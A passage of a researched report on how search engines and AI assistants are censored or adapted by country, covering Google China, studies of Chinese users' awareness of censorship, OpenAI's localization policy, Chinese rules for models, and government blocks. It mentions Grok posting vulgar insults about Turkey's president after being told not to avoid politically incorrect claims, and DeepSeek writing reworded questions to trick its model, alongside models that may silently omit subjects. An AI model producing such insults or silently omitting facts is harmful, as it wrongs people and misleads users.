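GreatFire concluded that Google had struck a deal with the government, but its only evidence of one was the timing. The deleted help page suggests that Google retreated deliberately, since a company that was only simplifying its software would have had little reason to hide that the feature had existed. Google confirmed the removal, but Engadget's *Google quietly removed search warning message in China in early December 2012* (2013) reported that Google's exact reasons remained unclear. A source in China told the Guardian that Google had come to see the technical dispute as "counterproductive", which would have been reason enough to remove the feature without a deal.

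### Removal requests on the public record

A notice reaches only people who make an affected search. Others can consult public records of what governments and private parties have asked search engines to remove. Google's German notice linked to one such archive, the Chilling Effects Clearinghouse, which Seltzer founded and which was renamed Lumen in 2015. It publishes copies, or at least descriptions, of the removal demands that companies choose to send it.

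Seltzer argued that removals from search especially need such a record. Website owners who receive a demand to remove a page can fight it or tell readers why the page is gone. When a search engine drops a page from its results, the owner may never find out, and readers who have never seen the site won't know it is missing. The archive let them see who was responsible, so they could appeal to Google or protest the law.

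In 2008, about 200,000 searchers a month followed the links from Google's sites outside the United States to Chilling Effects. This is rare direct evidence that users noticed a removal, and Seltzer took it to mean that many searchers were frustrated. But the number of people who saw a notice and ignored it is unknown, so 200,000 could be a large share or a tiny one. The clicks also don't show whether these searchers trusted Google less afterwards, or more because it had been open about the removal.

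In 2010 Google began to publish a transparency report, a regular count of the removal requests it receives from each government, and other companies followed. These reports showed which governments asked most often and how often the company complied. They could not show this for China because, as GreatFire pointed out, Google explained in its report that Chinese officials treat censorship demands as state secrets, so it could not disclose them. The counts also leave out whatever a company removes by guessing what a government wants. The reports are therefore more informative about governments that make formal demands than about those that rely on fear.

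After criticism of their conduct in China, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Members promise to interpret government demands narrowly and to tell users clearly when they have to remove something. Independent assessors periodically check whether each company has procedures for keeping these promises, but the public gets only a summary of their findings, with no list of what the company removed. Microsoft has remained a member, but the public learned what Bing censors in China through tests by Xia Chu and Citizen Lab.

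When someone in Europe searches for a person's name, Google usually displays a notice that it may have removed some results under data protection law. It shows the notice for most names, whether or not it has removed anything, because a notice that appeared only after a removal would reveal who had asked for one. This protects people who use the right to be forgotten, but searchers can't tell from the notice whether any results are missing.

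### Two predictions

If people notice that a search engine filters its results and trust it less, they should look elsewhere. The company would then lose users for filtering, and perhaps lose more if it were honest enough to display a notice. If people do not notice, they should go on using the engine as before, and their trust would be misplaced.

Users may differ, so the practical question is how many notice the filtering and what they do next. Some who notice may not mind. Someone who approves of the filter, or has long expected it, could see a removal notice every day and keep using the same search engine.

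### How many Chinese users knew?

Wang and Mark (2015), in *Internet Censorship in China*, surveyed Chinese internet users anonymously online from January to March 2014. They started with friends, colleagues and internet forums, and asked respondents to pass the survey on. Of the 502 people from mainland China whose answers they analysed, 69.5 percent said they were aware of internet censorship in the country, 4.8 percent said there was none, and 24.1 percent chose "don't know" or declined to answer.

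This figure could be too high or too low. The questionnaire began by defining censorship and giving examples, including the filtering of search results, so it may have prompted some people to recognise something they had not thought of as censorship. But some who chose "don't know" may have been politely avoiding a dangerous subject, as Wang and Mark acknowledge. About 90 percent of respondents had a university degree, compared with roughly a fifth of Chinese internet users. Since awareness rose with education, it was probably lower in the population as a whole.

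Even users who knew about censorship rarely encountered it or did not notice when they did. Although more than 85 percent of all respondents were online for over two hours a day, 37 percent of the aware users said they came across censorship no more than once a month. This is to be expected when filters remove results without leaving a gap.

Among users who were aware of internet censorship in China, 42.7 percent supported it, 30.4 percent opposed it, and most of the rest were neutral. They also said it seemed more normal to them at the time of the survey than they remembered it seeming when they first noticed it, on average about five years earlier. Wang and Mark call this change normalization. Their evidence is limited because they asked the same people about both dates in a single survey, and memories of old opinions are unreliable. But if people do get used to censorship, a notice that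 shocks them at first may have no effect a few years later.

People who encountered censorship more often were less likely to support it. This fits the prediction that visible filtering reduces support for censorship, but the causation could run the other way. People who already dislike the government's controls are more likely to search for forbidden subjects and run into the filter.

Wang and Mark also cite a finding that seems to point to much lower awareness. In a 2012 survey by the Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, 89 percent of Chinese users reportedly believed they had full access to all the information online. The Internet Society's *Global Internet User Survey Summary Report* (2012) does not give this figure, but it describes a similar question asked in all 20 countries surveyed. Nearly three quarters of all users strongly agreed that the internet let them seek any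 information that interested them. If the Chinese figure comes from that question, it is poor evidence that users were unaware of the filtering, because people can know that the government blocks websites and still find everything they personally want.

### Free access that half the students ignored

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether people would use uncensored sources if they could reach them easily. They studied about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. In December 2015 they gave a free 18-month subscription to a fast VPN to a random two thirds of the students who did not already have one. The subscription was worth $25 a month, and the VPN took less than a minute to set up and opened every site that China's firewall blocked.

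Chen and Yang also spent four months encouraging a random two thirds of the students to read foreign news. For the first two months, they sent a newsletter that described blocked news sites and pointed out that these sites often reported sensitive events differently from Chinese media. Over the next two months, they sent four quizzes. Students could earn $2.50 for each correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. To check whether the encouragement alone changed opinions, Chen and Yang gave it to some students without the VPN, and found that it did not.

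Only 55 percent of the students who got the VPN without encouragement ever activated it. By contrast, 86 percent of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service at the same time activated theirs within a week, so laziness about free offers does not explain the low rate. Those who did use the VPN spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Fear is an unlikely reason, because most of them used the VPN at least once to look at pornography, which China also bans, even though they knew the service logged their activity.

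The active users without encouragement spent an average of 17.5 minutes a day on Google and its related services, such as Gmail and Maps, more than on any other foreign site. Chen and Yang could not see what they searched for because the connection was encrypted. But these students had access to a search engine without Chinese filters every day, and it did not lead them to foreign news. An uncensored search engine may not by itself restore what a censored one hid, because it only returns results for what people search for.

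The newsletters had little effect, but the paid quizzes got students to read the New York Times. While the quizzes ran, students who had activated the VPN spent 5.6 minutes a week on the newspaper's site, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Their reading more than doubled in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about hidden offshore wealth that Chinese media did not cover. At the end of the experiment, 23 percent of the students who had received both the VPN and the encouragement paid to keep the service, compared with less than 1 percent of those who had never had it.

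Their knowledge and opinions changed too. They answered 0.9 more questions correctly in a quiz on seven recent events that China had censored, and did no better or worse than others on events that Chinese media had covered. They were 42 percent more likely to have heard of protests in Hong Kong and elsewhere in Greater China. They were no more likely to claim they had heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", a protest the researchers invented to catch people who were guessing. They trusted the central government 21 percent less than students who had not been reading foreign news did. They also trusted domestic news outlets less and foreign ones more.

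The new information made them more pessimistic about China's economy and more optimistic about America's, and their forecasts of American growth became less accurate. People who lose trust in a censored source can therefore trust its rivals too much.

Chen and Yang favor the explanation that the students had underestimated the value of foreign news. Fewer than 1 percent of the students said at the start that they were unaware of internet censorship, a much smaller share than in Wang and Mark's survey, as one would expect at elite universities in the capital. But they disagreed widely about how much the censors removed, and many thought they would learn little from a foreign report about an event they had already read about in domestic news.

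This is the best evidence for misplaced trust, but it contradicts the simple version of that prediction, which assumed that people trust a filtered source because they do not know about the filter. These students knew about the filter, and most still did not look elsewhere until someone paid them to spend a few minutes doing so. They lacked a sense of what was missing, and a notice like google.cn's, which said only that some results were missing, would have told them nothing new.

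The participants were elite students, who are more curious and better with technology than most Chinese users but also have more to gain from the existing system, so Chen and Yang could not say whether the effects would be larger or smaller in the wider population. About a quarter of the participants dropped out before the last survey, although at similar rates in every group. Knowledge also spread slowly among students. When one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate's chance of correctly answering a question about it rose by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers estimated that this was too little for the information to reach most students through friends.

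### When China blocked Instagram

An obvious restriction had a very different effect. On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which had millions of users in mainland China. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) examines how those users responded.

Hobbs and Roberts collected Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After China blocked Instagram, the average number of people in their sample who posted each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. Reaching Instagram from the mainland now required a tool such as a VPN, so about 53 percent of the active users already had one or quickly found one. Many were new to these tools. An app called VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on 28 September to the sixth the next day. Hobbs and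 Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got around the firewall to stay on Instagram, but this rests on rough assumptions about how many users post and how many tag their location.

A VPN installed to reach one blocked site also gives access to all the others. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600 percent on the day of the block. Most of the new users first followed entertainers and sports stars, and only 1 percent of their first ten posts mentioned politics in Hong Kong. By their second day, they mentioned it about as often as established users did. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people who evade a block to keep an old habit come across material the government had censored for years.

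The protests alone probably don't explain the jump in Twitter use, because they had begun three days earlier without one, and Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where the protests mattered most. The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Views of Chinese-language pages that China blocked rose by about 160,000 on the day of the Instagram block, and some of the largest increases the next day were for pages about the Tiananmen Square killings. But these counts cover readers worldwide, and some of the increase may have come from people in Hong Kong who were reminded of 1989 when they saw police use tear gas on protesters.

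This supports the prediction that people look elsewhere when they notice a restriction, but nothing in the data suggests that Instagram's users did so because they had lost trust in a source. They did so because they wanted their photographs back. Interest in Instagram itself did not grow, and nearly half of the active users gave up. If the block had made people curious about what the government was hiding, interest would have grown.

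Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a restriction is sudden, when the lost service has no good substitute, and when the government seldom punishes people for evading the block. A filtered search engine doesn't meet the first two conditions. It still works for nearly everything, so its users can keep their habits and have no urgent reason to install a VPN. Google's decline in China after 2010 is closer to the Instagram case, but it was gradual, and users could switch to Baidu. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that the government may have chosen the slow approach to wean people off Google without driving them to VPNs.

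Some people later lost this access. VPN companies reported growing disruption from November 2014, and the government reportedly upgraded the firewall in January 2015. Hobbs, Roberts and two colleagues later described a similar surge during the Covid-19 outbreak in early 2020, when more people in China evaded the firewall for news of the epidemic and also read unrelated censored material. This suggests that a crisis can have the same effect as a newly blocked app, although it still takes something more pressing than a few missing search results.

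### Trust in the search engine itself

None of these studies measured how much people trusted their search engine. Wang and Mark measured awareness of censorship and support for it, Chen and Yang measured trust in news outlets and government, and Hobbs and Roberts measured what people downloaded and read. People who lost trust in the government might still trust Baidu as much as before if they blamed the state for the gaps, or trust it much less if they thought Baidu should have told them.

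Surveys about trust in search mostly come from countries with little political filtering, and they find high levels of trust. In a 2012 American survey cited in *An Empirical Investigation On Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2017), 73 percent of search engine users said that most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy, and 66 percent called search engines a fair and unbiased source. According to research reviewed in the same paper, people often treat Google as the source of what they read rather than as a route to many sources. If so, they trust a page partly because Google listed it, and they may take a page's absence as a sign that nothing worth reading exists.

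Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021), in *Misplaced trust?*, examined whether people who trust Google understand how its results can be influenced. In early 2020 they surveyed a representative sample of 2,012 German internet users aged 16 to 69. They asked whether Google was fair and unbiased and whether the information people found through it was correct and trustworthy. Then they showed respondents pages of search results and asked them to mark which results a website owner could influence by paying Google, and which by designing the site to rank higher. Respondents who did badly on this task were more likely to trust and use Google.

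This finding is the closest match to the prediction that people keep trusting search when they do not notice what has shaped their results. But the study was about advertising, not censorship, and it found only a correlation. Learning how search works may make people more sceptical, or sceptical people may be more likely to learn how it works. By then, Google had been omitting sites from German users' results for at least 17 years, but the published questions on trust did not mention this.

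The evidence on trust in China is thin, and much of it concerns advertising as well as filtering. Sixth Tone reported that Baidu lost public trust after the 2016 death of Wei Zexi, a student who had received an ineffective cancer treatment at a hospital that advertised on the site. In an earlier survey described by Search Engine Journal, 35.7 percent of participants disliked the way Baidu mixed advertisements with ordinary results. Some also complained that the results left out Chinese-language pages from abroad and did not seem objective. The writer took these complaints as a sign that users had noticed the filtering. That is plausible for the missing foreign pages, but the advertisements could also explain why the results did not seem objective.

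In 2018, when Google was considering a return to China with a censored service, users of the Chinese site Sina Finance voted in an online poll on the two companies. Worldcrunch's *Looking for the right tech giant?* reported that Google was ahead when Sina took the poll down, within hours. Anyone could vote, and people who miss a banned service are especially likely to do so. At most the poll suggests that the plan to censor had not destroyed Google's reputation among those who voted.

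Advertising scandals may have hurt Baidu more visibly than filtering did because they had a named victim and the Chinese press could report them. A user harmed by a missing political page seldom finds out, and newspapers under the same censorship can't report the harm. Low public anger about filtering is therefore weak evidence that people have considered it and decided they don't mind.

It is also uncertain whether a search engine loses trust by being open. Schultheiß and Lewandowski describe an experiment by Ramos and Eickhoff in which people trusted a list of results more when it came with an explanation of how each search term had contributed to the ranking. A removal notice might not have the same effect, because news that a page is missing is less welcome than an explanation of why one ranks highly. But users might reasonably rely less on the results because they are incomplete, while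 thinking better of the company for admitting it. Surveys tend to combine these two judgments.

To settle this, a researcher would have to give two random groups the same filtered results, show only one of them a notice, and compare how much each group relied on the results and how often it looked elsewhere. Because the Beijing students already knew that censorship existed, a third group could get a notice describing what was missing. Google was well placed to learn something like this in 2012, when it turned its warnings on in May and off in December, but its spokesman declined to discuss the decision.

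## How are AI assistants being adapted to countries today?

Some governments ask a global developer to adapt an AI assistant to their country, as Estonia and the United Arab Emirates have asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. China requires its developers to build the state's limits into their products, and foreign companies that sell phones and cars there have turned to Chinese models to comply. Other assistants are unavailable in a country because the developer doesn't offer them there or the state blocks them. Some democracies have also set terms for the political content of models. Several of these arrangements resemble Google's compliance deal over google.cn.

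### What OpenAI lets a country change

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help governments build data centres and to provide their citizens with a version of ChatGPT localized "in their language and for their culture". The company described this as spreading "democratic AI" and as an alternative to authoritarian uses of the technology. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the first partner was the United Arab Emirates. The country is a federation of monarchies that allows no political parties.

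OpenAI published its rules for such adaptations on 6 February 2026 in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. It wrote that a locally relevant assistant speaks the local language with a local accent, respects local law, and reflects cultural norms and values. It took the limits on localization from its Model Spec, its public description of how it intends its models to behave.

Some limits apply to OpenAI's models in every country. OpenAI will not allow them to enable violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also prohibits using them to manipulate or exclude people on a large scale or to erode civic participation, and it commits to protecting users' privacy.

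OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, mainly ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to trustworthy safety information. A localized version may use a different language or tone, but it must give the same facts with the same balance. When a law requires an omission, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. ChatGPT will also identify anything it has added.

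This notice would be more specific than google.cn's, so even the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment might have learned something from it. Google's German notice linked to the official order, but OpenAI has not promised to do the same or to publish a count of omissions by country. Without such links or counts, outsiders would have to work out the extent of the filtering from individual conversations.

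One of the policy's two large exceptions is legal compliance, which the October 2025 Model Spec exempts from the rule that localization may not override binding principles (OpenAI, 2025). A national law can therefore change the balance of facts in ChatGPT's answers. If a country banned any mention of a massacre, ChatGPT could leave it out, provided it told the user that something was missing.

The other exception is for assistants supplied by outside developers or by organizations that buy ChatGPT for their members. OpenAI encourages these suppliers to follow the consumer promises but does not require it, "as it may not make sense in all cases".

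| Commitment | ChatGPT for consumers | Versions run by an organization or outside developer |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Required | Required |
| Protection of privacy | Required | Required |
| Easy access to safety information | Required | Encouraged |
| No change to the substance or balance of facts | Required, unless the law demands a change | Encouraged |
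| Notice of legal omissions and of additions | Required | Encouraged |

OpenAI defends the looser rules by saying that people can always use the consumer version, much as Google pointed to the link from google.cn to google.com. Both defenses depend on the government keeping the alternative accessible.

The Model Spec also ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the highest rules, and only OpenAI can change those on the next level. Instructions from outside developers rank below these, followed by instructions from users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which an explicit instruction can override. A ministry that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model would rank as a developer, so it could instruct the model to argue the government's position. OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise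 objectivity through its own system messages in consumer ChatGPT.

All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec and that training can teach them things it did not intend. A separate filter that deletes a sentence can easily trigger the promised notice, but a model that has learned in post-training to avoid a subject may leave it out without notice. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. The summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) covers matters such as conversations with teenagers and questions based on false premises, but no change to localization.

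### A tutor for Estonian schools

The localization policy named one pilot, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. The pilot is part of AI Leap, a national programme whose first year covered all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes how the student app differs from ordinary ChatGPT. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, ChatGPT writes a polished one, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Developers continually test the app against 19 criteria written by Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

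Ivo Visak, AI Leap's chief executive, told Thian in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that students mix schoolwork with personal problems, so the app has to direct someone in danger to Estonian youth services and to 112, Europe's emergency number, instead of the American 911. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models added or substituted American answers on this kind of question. AI Leap also works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve the models' Estonian and their cultural accuracy.

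Neither account describes any political restriction on the app's answers. Estonia has adapted the language, the teaching method and local facts. These changes take nothing away from a student who asks about a disputed subject elsewhere. The pilot is therefore a good example of harmless localization, but it is a poor test of OpenAI's policy because nobody seems to have asked the company to omit anything. The app also runs on ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to institutions, so the consumer promises on facts and notices apparently don't apply to it.

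Estonia's AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which worked on it from January to June 2026. One of the assessment's 12 risks is "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign provider could convey values at odds with those of the Estonian state. Another is that the app may draw too little on the Estonian curriculum and culture. The experts also warned that an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure than one from a foreign company, so replacing OpenAI would carry risks too.

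Students gained access in late January 2026, after parliament had changed the law to allow AI applications in formal teaching. By March, 7,700 had activated an account, and just under half of them used it weekly. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "reaches" over 20,000 Estonian students. That figure probably includes everyone eligible for an account. The programme was due to extend to vocational schools in the new school year, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

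Early ratings of the app were poor. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's November 2026 report on education, reports that 182 people gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score, roughly the percentage who would recommend it minus the percentage who would not, was −27.5. Students may dislike a tutor that makes them work and still learn from it. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI to test whether they do, but OpenAI's November report contained no results on learning.

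### A version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI group, on a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42's chairman is a brother of the UAE's president and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the government's use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

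OpenAI would also continue to offer the global ChatGPT in the UAE. The company planned to restrict answers where Emirati law prohibits the content, and to tell users when it had done so. As an example, Albergotti said that in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, someone who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violated local law.

Much of this is compatible with the policy. Fluency in the Emirati dialect is a change of language, and OpenAI's rules for consumers allow omissions for legal reasons if users are notified. But the policy leaves open how much of an answer can be omitted, as Albergotti's example shows. ChatGPT could say that the whole question is unlawful, which would explain why it had not answered but withhold even the facts about gay rights that no law had banned. Or it could answer the question and mark the one part it had left out. OpenAI's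 promise to name the "type of information removed" suggests the second approach but does not clearly rule out the first.

A political line is harder to reconcile with the policy. An assistant that leaves out inconvenient facts to defend the monarchy's view of a regional war, for example, has changed the substance and balance of what it presents. In consumer ChatGPT, this would break OpenAI's promise unless a law required it. In a government version it might not, because OpenAI only encourages those customers to keep the balance of facts. The ban on large-scale manipulation would still apply, but OpenAI has not published how it distinguishes persuasion by a government from manipulation.

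Much depends on who uses the government version. If officials use it to draft letters, its loyal tone adds little, because their employer already expects one. If the government puts it on a public website or in schools, citizens would get political answers from it without the protections of consumer ChatGPT. They could still open the consumer version, but many might not bother, just as many of the Beijing students never activated their free VPN.

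The evidence for the political line is also weaker than the evidence for the project itself. OpenAI officials confirmed that a government version was in development. The claim about its political aim comes from one unnamed person, who described what the UAE hoped for, and Albergotti noted that the details were still under discussion. OpenAI did have reasons to accommodate the UAE. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another 50 billion dollars. Google needed only a licence from China in 2005, but OpenAI depends on people close to the UAE state for customers, computing sites and capital.

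On 2 November 2026 Altman went to Abu Dhabi, in the UAE, to sign four agreements. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system that helps officials check applications for permits and certificates. The government turns a set of its regulations into a form that AI can read, and each assessment refers back to the rule behind it. Officials make the final decision. The first pilot already covers food imports. This is the least controversial kind of adaptation to a country, since an import permit has to satisfy local rules.

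The other agreements cover the oil company ADNOC, the sovereign investor Mubadala, and a five-year plan with the G42 subsidiary Inception42 to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and education. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, which carries the state news agency's account, mentions no ChatGPT tuned to Emirati politics or speech law, and neither does Stanciuc's account. A state news agency would have little reason to advertise such a feature, so the omission does not show that OpenAI abandoned the project. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) cites an Abu Dhabi official as saying that the partnership had begun early in the year. This fits the timing of Semafor's report but does not confirm its contents.

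The models for the permit system run in data centres inside the UAE. OpenAI has offered this arrangement to business customers there since August 2026, and the UAE is only its third such market, according to Middle East AI News. Where a model runs doesn't determine what it answers. But if the government keeps a politically tuned version on its own systems, it will be much harder for outsiders to test than Bing, which Citizen Lab could search from Toronto.

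The first group of governments in OpenAI's education programme includes Kazakhstan, Jordan and the UAE, all of which restrict political speech. OpenAI has said that more than 84,000 teachers in Kazakhstan completed its training, but not whether any government in the group asked for limits on answers.

### China's rules for its own developers

Most assistants used in China come from domestic developers, which need the government's approval, so the government does not have to negotiate with a foreign company over what those assistants answer. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. As Yu explains, they require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that subverts state authority or threatens national security. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer has to pass a security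 assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had approved 40 models and applications by early 2024 and, by its own count, 302 by the end of that year.

The measures cover services for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally or offers only to customers abroad. They also let the authorities block foreign services that break the rules.

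In February 2024 a national standards committee turned the broad wording into specific requirements. Developers must check samples of their training text and reject sources with too much unlawful material. They must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

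Chinese regulators did little to discourage search companies from removing too much, but an AI developer can fail its assessment if its model refuses too often. This limit on refusals doesn't give users all the lawful information they want, because the answers must also satisfy the content rules. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and revolutionary heroes. An assistant has to produce an acceptable account of these subjects, even though a search engine could comply by leaving a page out.

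Developers meet these demands by filtering the training text, by post-training, and by screening questions and replies for keywords. In 2023 the security company Qihoo 360 publicly demonstrated its keyword filter when it launched a model. DeepSeek had 20 people write test cases, including reworded questions meant to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer. These controls can also make answers incoherent. When Yu asked Qianwen on its Chinese platform whether China has the rule of law, the model produced phrases such as "the rule of Frosty", while its answer on Hugging Face was coherent.

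This is a compliance deal like google.cn's, except that the state checks the result earlier. Google launched before being checked and censored what the firewall blocked, whereas an AI developer has to show its test results before releasing its product to the public. The tests give developers a clearer idea of what officials want than Google had, although nobody can list in advance every answer a model might give.

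### Foreign products with a Chinese model inside

A foreign company can avoid registering its own model by using one that already has approval. When Samsung launched its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024, the Chinese version used Baidu's Ernie model for some features that relied on Google's Gemini elsewhere. In August 2025 Tesla introduced a voice assistant for its Chinese cars that used models from DeepSeek and ByteDance. Its American cars had Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

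Apple's plan was more complicated because its phones run some of Apple's own models. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had chosen his company as a partner for AI features on iPhones in China. Bloomberg reported that Apple would keep its own models on the phone and add Alibaba software that would filter and adjust their output to meet the government's requirements. American officials and members of Congress questioned the arrangement that spring, and in mid-2025 Apple was still waiting for Chinese approval.

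If Apple's arrangement works as Bloomberg described, Apple could leave most decisions about what to filter to Alibaba, which knows the regulator better and has a large Chinese business to protect. Google had to decide for itself what to remove from google.cn and defend those decisions to Congress. iPhone users would see Apple's name on the phone but might not know which company had withheld an answer.

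Search offers a precedent involving the same partner. Yahoo handed its Chinese business to Alibaba in 2005, and Yahoo China did worst of the three foreign engines in Human Rights Watch's 2006 test. A local partner may filter more heavily because it has more to lose, although a single small test can't show that the partnership caused the difference.

Samsung and Tesla use local models in China and different models elsewhere, which at least confines the Chinese restrictions to products sold in China. Apple's filter layer would do the same only if Apple kept it off phones sold in other countries.

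### Staying away and being blocked

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, Russia or Iran. In July 2024 it also began blocking developers in China who had been using its models through its API. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. Both companies cited security and legal reasons for these limits, not objections to censorship. Google had served Chinese users for a decade before its exit in 2010, whereas ChatGPT has never been officially available in China.

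Governments have also blocked assistants, sometimes briefly, to get changes from the company. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. It returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the episode with a difference-in-differences analysis of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub. In the first two working days, Italian programmers' output fell by about half relative to programmers elsewhere in Europe, then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing the block rose, as it did in China after the Instagram block.

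On 9 July 2025, an Ankara court ordered a block on a number of posts by Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users publicly on the social network X. The court did not block the chatbot itself, although many headlines suggested broader action. Grok had produced vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, and prosecutors opened an investigation. A minister said a complete ban was possible if necessary.

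Grok's answers were posts with web addresses, so the court could use the old method of listing addresses, just as Russia's register lists websites. An answer in a private conversation has no address, and the model may word it differently for the next user. A government that objects to private answers therefore has to either block the whole service or get the developer to change the assistant.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok itself in January 2026, after users made it produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both restored access within weeks, once X promised safeguards. Like the Italian case, these blocks ended in something close to a compliance deal, but the complaint and the demand were public. They also concerned privacy and abuse rather than political facts, so the company could agree without hiding anything the public needed to know.

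### Political conditions in democracies

Democratic governments also object to models' political answers. In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister said the reply broke Indian law. On 1 March the government issued an advisory, of uncertain legal force, that asked companies to get its permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested models to Indian users. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after protests from the industry.

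The United States has used its purchasing power to influence how AI assistants answer. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They also may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

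The first principle is hard to object to and closely resembles OpenAI's own promise on objectivity. The second is less neutral than its name suggests. Trump's order counts incorporating concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of DEI, although researchers and voters disagree about both, and it names no comparable dogma on the political right. A developer worried about a contract might make its model avoid these subjects or treat them more sceptically than the evidence warrants.

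In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on carrying out the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies can ask a company for documents about its model and for a way to report biased answers. A company that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

Like a search compliance deal, this order offers companies business in return for changing what users see, but the penalty for refusing is much smaller. A company that refuses loses federal customers but can still serve everyone else in the country. The terms are also public, unlike China's instructions to search engines. The order applies only to models that the government buys, so a developer can comply by making a separate federal version and leaving the public one unchanged. A developer that prefers to maintain a single model may instead retrain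 it to suit the government, and users in other countries would then get the same answers as a federal employee.

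## How far do AI answers already differ by developer and language?

Most measurements concern Chinese models, whose developers must satisfy the government's content rules before release. Researchers have asked these models and American ones political questions in Chinese and English, and recorded how often each refused, got the facts wrong or repeated the official position. The differences are large on some subjects and hard to find on others, and depend a good deal on what the researchers chose to count.

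### Refusals and errors in nine models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations because a model's answers can vary. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was very short and contained a typical phrase of apology or inability.

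In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, even when refusals were excluded.

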